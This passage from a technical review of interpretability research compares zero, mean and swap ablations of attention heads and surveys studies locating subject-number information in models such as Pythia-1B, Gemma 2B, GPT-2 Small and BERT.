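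The same study warns of an easy programming mistake, which is to zero part of the attention layer's output after the final projection has mixed the heads together. Scores computed this way had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

### Zero on a scale from original to swapped

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, by Ahmad and colleagues, places all these replacements on one scale. The original value is at +1, the swapped value at −1, and their midpoint at 0. They call a position on this scale a dose, written λ.

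Let a be a component's value on the original prompt and a′ its value on the swapped one. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2, and the difference is D = a′ − a. The value at dose λ is:

a(λ) = m − λD/2

Setting λ to 1 gives a, and setting it to −1 gives a′. Solving for λ gives the dose of any replacement value v:

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/D

For zero, v = 0, so the dose is 2m/D. Three pairs of values show how much this can vary:

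| Original | Swapped | m | D | Dose of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 5.5 | −1 | −11 |
| 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 1 | +11 |

In the first row, zero is halfway between the two values, so it removes the information about number and adds nothing. In the second, the swap lowers the value from 6 to 5, while zeroing moves it six times as far in the same direction. The third row exchanges the prompts, so the swap raises the value from 5 to 6, while zeroing moves it five times as far in the opposite direction. So when a head barely responds to number, zeroing it can cause a much larger change than the swap, and the starting prompt determines whether that change is in the same direction as the swap or the opposite one.

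Suppose the component's value is 6 on a singular prompt and 5 on its plural partner, and each unit adds 1 to the log odds of the singular verb. Zeroing the component lowers the log odds of the right verb by 6 on the singular prompt and raises them by 5 on the plural one. The resulting scores for the agreement ratio y are 402 and −0.99, with a mean of 201, whereas the swap scores 1.72 on either prompt. On a logarithmic scale, the average effect of zeroing is 0.5, half that of the swap. The doses of −11 and +11 average to 0, but their effects cancel only if the model responds linearly over the whole range.

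If the component's value is the same on both prompts, D is zero and the dose is undefined. Replacing the value with zero therefore has no position on the scale for a head like C.

The formula also applies to a single number, or to one direction of a vector, while a head's output is a whole vector. Suppose a head writes (1, 4) on the singular prompt and (−1, 4) on the plural one. Replacing the first coordinate with zero gives the neutral dose of 0. But zeroing the whole head also changes the second coordinate from 4 to 0, while the swap leaves it at 4. The dose doesn't include this change, so a dose near 0 doesn't guarantee that zeroing the whole head is a mild intervention.

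A matched prompt always gives a dose of −1. A random prompt gives a dose near +1 if its subject has the same number as the original and near −1 if it has the other. An average over a balanced dataset gives a dose of 0 on average, but the dose for one pair can be large if D is small. It reached a magnitude of 5.1 in Ahmad and colleagues' data. For GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues calculated the dose from averaging at heads 9-6 and 9-9 on the "Mary" and "John" task. The median was close to 0 for both heads, but the dose was beyond ±1 on 40% of prompt pairs for head 9-6 and on 8% for head 9-9.

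### Evidence for the scale and the claim about compensation

The dose formula is simple arithmetic and holds for any pair of values. Ahmad and colleagues also make an empirical claim, that later parts of a model respond to the dose in a straight line:

contribution = c + γλ

The researchers tested this on four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect of changing a true statement to a false one. They set these neurons to different doses and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units.

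The lines fitted to doses of +1, 0 and −1 explained between 65% and 91% of the variance in contributions at +½ and −½, depending on the model. Since the new doses lie between the old ones, this shows that the response is smooth but not that it is exactly straight. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight lines predicted the new contributions better than the fitted lines did. Beyond −1 the response usually levelled off, so the fitted lines can't predict the effect of a dose like −11.

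Of the 68 units, 52 had negative slopes, meaning they contributed more to the right verdict as the main signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights and cite them as evidence that compensation is the release of existing opposition.

Varying the doses of heads 9-6 and 9-9, which copy the right name to the output, produced the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Seven of ten later heads responded linearly, all with negative slopes, and earlier work had labelled five of the seven as backups. Head 10-7, which was already known to suppress the right name, had by far the steepest slope.

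A negative slope is weaker evidence against backups than this suggests. For example, a unit whose contribution is 0.3 − 0.3λ contributes 0 in the intact model (λ = 1) and 0.3 when the signal is gone (λ = 0). Ahmad and colleagues would say that the unit always opposes the signal and that something else cancels the opposition. Someone who could see only the unit's total contribution would call it a backup. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their results don't rule out units that become active only after a removal.

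Their test of normalisation doesn't apply to zeroing either, because they changed the dose by moving values towards the swapped ones. They calculate that rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the change in the units they checked, but note that researchers who delete a component still need to control for it.

### Measured comparisons

Recent studies disagree about how much the choice of replacement matters, partly because they measure different things. In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues used a fast approximation to activation patching to find circuits, the parts of a model that perform a task. As replacements, they tried averages, values from matched prompts and a simplified form of optimal ablation, but not zero. They scored circuits by their average distance from the full model's behaviour across many circuit sizes, so a score of 0 is best.

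| Model and task | Average | Matched prompt | Learned constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, "Mary" and "John" | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5, "Mary" and "John" | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Random circuits score about 0.7, so all three replacements find circuits that are better than random. Matched prompts score much better in GPT-2 Small, but as Mueller and colleagues point out, the benchmark also uses matched prompts to evaluate the circuits, which favours circuits found in the same way. They also tested the methods on a small model with a known circuit, where the evaluation doesn't depend on a replacement value. There, the average (0.78) and the learned constant (0.77) did slightly better than matched prompts (0.73), on a scale where 1 is perfect.

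Zeros and averages often give similar results when researchers remove a group of components they have already chosen. Li and Subramani removed circuits of heads and feed-forward blocks from five models and measured the loss of accuracy on six tasks. The losses from the two replacements had a correlation of 0.97. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads that matter for mathematics from Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on a set of school maths problems fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model learned from examples to add one to every sum. Removing the responsible heads made it return to ordinary addition every time, whether they were replaced with zeros, averages or values from matched prompts.

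These results don't show that the replacements would rank single heads in the same order, because removing a group that contains the important heads may ruin performance under any replacement. Li and Subramani also found that removing one task's circuit often damaged a second task about as much as removing the second task's own circuit. This happened with both zeros and averages, so agreement between the two doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task.

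Replacement values matter more when a study keeps a few heads and removes all the others. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) did this while adapting models to languages with little training data, and results varied more with zeros than with averages. In one model, the study identified a circuit, but keeping a different set of heads preserved the most accuracy on several languages. Removing that set still did much less damage than removing the circuit. The study suggests that zeroing so many heads may also remove some that interfere with the task.

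Gong and colleagues tested how well the effects of removing single heads identify the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, zero values scored 0.603, the lowest of the replacements they tried. Values from random prompts scored 0.691, and average values scored 0.753.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) made the comparison closest to subject-verb agreement in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. In seven models, they found the units that responded most to each of 67 grammatical patterns, including several kinds of agreement, and replaced the units' values with zero or with an average. The units were single entries in the running representation, not attention heads. Across the patterns, the accuracy losses from the two replacements correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, but at only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in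 GPT-2 XL.

In the five models with near-perfect correlations, the average was almost zero, so the two interventions were nearly the same. GPT-2 XL's averages were often well away from zero. Each average was taken over all units in all layers, so every unit received the same replacement, which may differ a lot from that unit's own average. The GPT-2 XL result and Li and Janson's correlation of 0.590 both come from the GPT-2 family, where the choice of zero seems to matter especially. None of these comparisons includes a ranking of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads on subject-verb agreement, so they don't show how much the rankings of Finlayson and colleagues would change with an average in place of zero.

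## Later studies of the heads that carry subject number

Finlayson and colleagues concluded that attention heads seem robust to swapping the subject's number. Later results from other models contradict this as a general claim. Researchers who swapped head outputs usually found that one or a few heads accounted for much of the effect. The evidence for GPT-2 Small is still weak.

### One strong head in Pythia-1B

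The clearest case is Pythia-1B, an open model with 16 layers of 8 heads. Yao and colleagues gave it sentence openings such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors" and compared the probabilities of singular and plural forms of "be" and "have". They changed one head at a time, and only at the last word before the verb. They replaced the head's output with its output from the matching sentence whose subject had the other number in one test, and with its average output over many sentences in another.

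Head 13-7 stood out in both tests. The agreement gap, the study's logarithmic measure of preference for the right verb, was 3.48 in the intact model. Swapping the head's output lowered it to −1.25, so the model preferred the wrong verb. Swapping the subject itself would have lowered it to −3.48, so the head accounted for 68% of that change. Averaging the head's output lowered the gap to 1.15, a loss of 67%.

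The swap moved the gap by 4.73 and averaging moved it by 2.33, about half as far. We would expect this ratio from a head that carries number and simply adds to the log odds, like head A in the worked model. On Finlayson and colleagues' scale, a fall of 4.73 multiplies y by about 113, so the head would score about 112 on a typical prompt.

Almost all of the head's effect lies along a single direction in its 256-dimensional output, measured before the final projection. Swapping the output along this learned direction accounted for 71% of the change in the gap, slightly more than swapping the whole output did. Swapping the other 255 dimensions accounted for −3%.

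Head 13-7 was not always the most important. Yao and colleagues scored each head at several points in training, using the lower of its swap and averaging percentages:

| Training step | Head 15-7 | Head 15-2 | Head 13-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 (end) | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The model had already learned agreement by step 2,000, so the job moved from one head to another while the model's behaviour barely changed.

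Yao and colleagues also tested ten versions of a smaller model, Pythia-410M, trained from different random starting points. The leading head's final score ranged from 32% to 88% and was above 50% in seven of the ten versions. The leading head was always in the top third of the layers. In six versions, a different head had led at step 2,000. The same architecture can therefore concentrate agreement in one head or spread it over several.

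### Adverbs and simple sentences in Pythia-1B

The Pythia results are also relevant to whether models use separate mechanisms for subjects next to the verb and subjects separated from it, and to the role of adverbs. Yao and colleagues formed a small circuit from head 13-7 and 18 neurons. In sentences with a prepositional phrase, swapping the whole circuit produced 83% of the effect of swapping the subject. The figure was 78% to 89% in simple sentences and relative clauses, and 82% in 80 sentences from Wikipedia.

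Adding an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", cut this to 42%. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons in the last two layers may read number only when the preceding word belongs to a noun phrase. Finlayson and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 Small, where zeroing the uppermost heads had consistently positive effects except in sentences with adverbs. Both models may finish the computation differently after an adverb, though in Pythia the difference could come from the neurons rather than the head.

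The evidence is mixed on whether simple and longer sentences share a mechanism. Inserting the circuit's values from longer sentences into simple ones produced 85% to 93% of the full effect, which suggests they do, but inserting values from simple sentences into longer ones produced only 53% to 59%.

### The same heads in English and Spanish

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) had already found a dominant head in Gemma 2B, a small Google model. The researchers used pairs such as "The executive that embarrassed the manager" and "The executives that embarrassed the manager", which continue with "has" and "have" respectively. They ran the model on one sentence of each pair, replaced a head's output at the last word with its output from the other sentence, and measured the change in the logit difference between the two verbs.

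Head 13-7 had the largest effect and head 17-4 the second largest. (Pythia-1B's leading head is also labelled 13-7, but this is a coincidence, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily.) Head 17-7 had a negative effect, meaning that it reduced the model's preference for the correct verb. The effects of all three heads had the same signs in Spanish.

Head 10-9 in GPT-2 Small has negative scores that could be an artefact of swapping only attention weights. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found their negative head by swapping whole outputs, so at least one model has a head that really opposes agreement.

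Head 13-7's outputs for singular and plural subjects separate clearly along one direction. A neuron in the same layer's feed-forward block responds to this direction. Its activation is positive for plural subjects, which promotes "are" and "were", and negative for singular subjects, which promotes "is" and "has".

To test whether the direction controls the verb, Ferrando and Costa-jussà estimated it from 50 English examples and added it to the head's output on Spanish prompts. The model switched from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting the direction did the reverse. However, they made the added vector as long as the head's entire output, which may be a larger change than a new subject would cause. The test shows that the direction can control the verb, but not how much the head normally contributes.

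### Head maps across 29 languages

Gidi and colleagues extended the comparison to 29 languages and six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Their prompts contain a verb and a pronoun, as in "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he". They swapped head outputs between two prompts in the same language, for example from "they" to "he", and measured how much of the difference between the two verb endings each head restored. This gave a map of head scores for each language, and they compared the maps.

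Among languages that conjugate verbs, maps from the same model had an average correlation of 0.59. The average was 0.54 in one direction and 0.56 in the other for "he" versus "they", the contrast closest to the English agreement task. In all six models, the English maps were more similar to those of the conjugating languages when the contrast involved the third-person singular, where English marks agreement.

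If the scores were only noise, as Finlayson and colleagues suspected of theirs, we would not expect maps from different languages to match this well. But Gidi and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, so two maps could correlate partly because heads in certain layers have larger effects of either sign. The comparison would also count a head as a match if it helped agreement in one language and opposed it in another.

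Attention weights are a poor guide to these heads. In conjugating languages, the 20 highest-scoring heads gave the pronoun only about 29% of their attention on average, and most of the rest went to words other than the named verb. Ferrando and Costa-jussà likewise found that Gemma's head 13-7 attends broadly, although it carries more of the number signal than any other head.

### GPT-2 Small

Africa's is the only later study of agreement heads in the model that Finlayson and colleagues used. It compares prompts such as "Alice", which takes "walks", and "Alice and Bob", which takes "walk". Africa replaced each head's activation with its activation from a contrasting prompt and measured the change in the logit difference. Head 11-7 had the largest effect, and the heads with the second and fourth largest effects were also in layer 11.

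Africa then searched for a group of heads that could perform the task while values from random prompts disrupted all the other heads. For singular names, 12 heads reached an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the full model. For plural subjects, 23 heads reached only 0.53, compared with 0.88 for the full model. Guessing between two verb forms would give 0.5, so the search essentially failed for plurals.

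Two heads in layer 0 (0-4 and 0-8) and three in layer 11 (11-4, 11-6 and 11-7) were important in every setting. None of them is among the four heads that Finlayson and colleagues singled out.

These results are weak evidence about number, partly because the model hardly distinguished the verb forms in the first place. With a regular present-tense verb, the average logit difference in favour of the correct form was 0.46 after a single name and 1.13 after two. This implies that changing the subject's number shifts the ratio between the verb forms' probabilities about fivefold, whereas Finlayson and colleagues found changes in the thousands, so the heads had a much smaller effect to carry.

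The contrasting prompts also differ in length ("Alice and Bob" has two more words than "Alice"), and Africa does not explain how the activations were lined up. Some settings test tense ("walked" against "walk") instead of number, so heads that matter in every setting may deal with verb forms in general. Africa also acknowledges that the heads may simply attend to the first word or to a name.

### Number that travels through other words

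Attention heads can move number from the subject to the last word before the verb either directly or through the words in between. Studies that change heads only at that last word detect the final step of either route but miss any earlier steps.

Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2022), in *Assessing the Capacity of Transformer to Abstract Syntactic Representations*, tested these routes in French. They trained their own transformer, with 16 layers of 16 heads, and used sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb. When the model predicted the verb, they set the attention to chosen words to zero in every head. Other words could still attend to the chosen words, so information about number could reach the prediction indirectly.

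The table shows how often the model then preferred the right verb. Only 269 sentences were in the hardest group, where none of five shortcuts, such as copying the number of the nearest noun, gives the right answer.

| Words hidden when predicting the verb | All sentences | Hardest sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 94.1% |
| The relative pronoun *que* | 96.7% | 89.3% |
| The subject and its modifiers | 89.1% | 67.9% |
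| The subject, its modifiers and *que* | 86.0% | 63.8% |
| All words between subject and verb except *que* | 82.0% | 51.0% |

Hiding the words in between did more damage than hiding the subject. A simple classifier could recover the verb's number from those words with 93% accuracy. Li and colleagues think the model may also use the words in between to find where the relative clause ends, so lost number information may not account for all the damage.

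The route also depends on the grammar. French past participles can agree with an object that comes before them, as in "les cadeaux que le directeur a acceptés" ("the gifts that the director accepted"). Hiding *que* cut accuracy on this agreement from 94.6% to 78.8%, a much larger drop than for subject-verb agreement. The wording is similar in both cases, but in the participle case *que* stands for the object that the participle agrees with.

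The other models also show signs of indirect routes. When Yao and colleagues swapped only what head 13-7 in Pythia-1B draws from a single word, the effect was 0.38 for the subject, 0.18 for the preposition, and almost zero for the determiners and the second noun. Something must have copied the subject's number to the preposition before layer 13. In Gemma 2B, "that" and "embarrassed" also gained information about the subject in the middle layers.

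### Erasing and reversing number in BERT

Finding where number is stored doesn't require testing heads. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, changed the running representation itself in BERT, which predicts missing words. They trained simple classifiers to tell singular from plural subjects and used them to find up to eight directions, b₁ to bₖ, that encode number among the representation's 768 dimensions. If λ₁ to λₖ are a representation's coordinates along these directions, the altered version is:

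h′ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ)

Setting α to 1 zeroes these coordinates, which erases number and should lower accuracy to about 50%. Setting it to 2 reverses their signs, which should encode the opposite number and lower accuracy towards zero. These settings resemble zeroing and swapping a head, except that they leave everything unrelated to number in place.

The effect depended on the layer and on which words Hao and Linzen changed:

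- In layers 0 to 6, changing only the subject brought accuracy close to zero if no other word revealed its number.
- In sentences like "The author that admires the teachers", where "admires" also shows that the subject is singular, changing the subject alone had no effect. Neither did changing both the subject and "admires".
- In layer 8, changing every word lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 15.4%, while changing only the subject lowered it to 57.5%.
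- In layer 12, changing the position of the missing verb lowered accuracy to 7.6%, but only with directions learned at that position.

Number therefore starts at the subject, spreads to other words in the middle layers and ends up at the verb. The results were similar in 25 other versions of BERT trained from different starting points. The change also left predictions of words other than nouns and verbs intact, whereas the same change along eight random directions multiplied the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts words, by about 53.

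These figures come from the strongest setting, α = 5, which flips the sign of each coordinate and quadruples its size. If the encoding is centred on zero, this is a dose of about −4 on Ahmad and colleagues' scale, where the swapped value is −1. Weaker settings gave the same pattern with smaller effects. So the low accuracies show that these directions can control the verb, but they overstate the effect of an ordinary change of subject.

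Hao and Linzen contrast the large effects they found with the small ones in earlier work, including that of Finlayson and colleagues. Part of the difference is that Finlayson and colleagues changed single heads or neurons. If several words carry the subject's number by the middle layers, changing one head can leave most of that information intact.

### Possible reasons for the different results

The table compares the later head studies with the original one.

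| Study | Model | Replaced | Word position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | head "value" | not reported | no clearly strong head |
| Africa | GPT-2 Small | head activation | not reported | 11-7 leads, weak agreement signal |
| Ferrando and Costa-jussà | Gemma 2B | head output | last word | 13-7 leads, 17-7 opposes |
| Yao and colleagues | Pythia-1B | head output | last word | 13-7 carries 68% |
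| Yao and colleagues | Pythia-410M, ten versions | head output | last word | leading head carries at least 32% to 88% |

The outcome measure can't explain why Finlayson and colleagues found no strong head, because relative changes in y exaggerate strong positive effects. In every version of Pythia-410M, the leading head carried at least 32% of the change. If swapping the subject changed y only 100-fold, a head that carried 32% would score about 3.4. Scores can't fall below −1, so a few heads like this would make it hard for the scores to sum to nearly zero, as they did for most structures in GPT-2 Small.

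The studies differ in the direction of the swap, but this is also unlikely to be a cause, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.996 between the two directions for agreement.

The choice of model could be part of the reason. The ten versions of Pythia-410M differed widely in how much they relied on one head, so GPT-2 Small may spread subject number across more heads than any of them. Head size doesn't explain the difference, because heads in both models have 64 dimensions.

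Two other explanations concern what Finlayson and colleagues replaced. If they swapped only attention weights, they would have missed heads that carry number in their value vectors. Pythia-1B's head 13-7 may well be one. In earlier layers, several neurons at the subject are active for plural nouns and almost inactive for singular ones. One in layer 9 averages 3.55 for plurals and −0.11 for singulars. The subject's value vector in head 13-7 could easily pick up this difference, even if the attention weights stay the same.

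Alternatively, they may have replaced values only at the subject. In "The mother behind the cars", this would not affect any head that carries the number to "cars", where the strong heads in Pythia and Gemma act.

The later studies make both explanations more plausible, since swapping a head's whole output at the last word does reveal heads with strong effects. They don't show which explanation is right, because none of them compared a weights-only swap with an output swap on the same heads. The evidence favours the weights-only explanation over the idea that heads in general carry little information about number, but it doesn't rule out a real difference in GPT-2 Small.

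### Zeroing and swapping the same heads

No study since 2021 appears to have zeroed a set of heads, swapped the subject's number in those same heads, and reported how well the two rankings agree. Kryvosheieva and colleagues zeroed and averaged the same units but did not swap them. They also chose the units by comparing grammatical with ungrammatical sentences, rather than singular with plural subjects.

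Yao and colleagues came closest, because they swapped and averaged every head. They found that the two tests agreed almost exactly for head 13-7 in Pythia-1B, at 68% and 67%, but for the other heads they report only the lower of the two percentages. A head that scored 60% on one test and 2% on the other would appear as 2%, so the published scores don't show the disagreements that a rank correlation would measure.

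Averaging also can't replace zeroing, because averaging and swapping both miss heads like head C in the worked model, whose output is the same for singular and plural subjects. Yao and colleagues report that one evaluation takes one or two seconds on a single graphics processor, so adding the zero intervention for all 128 heads of Pythia-1B would take about four minutes at most.
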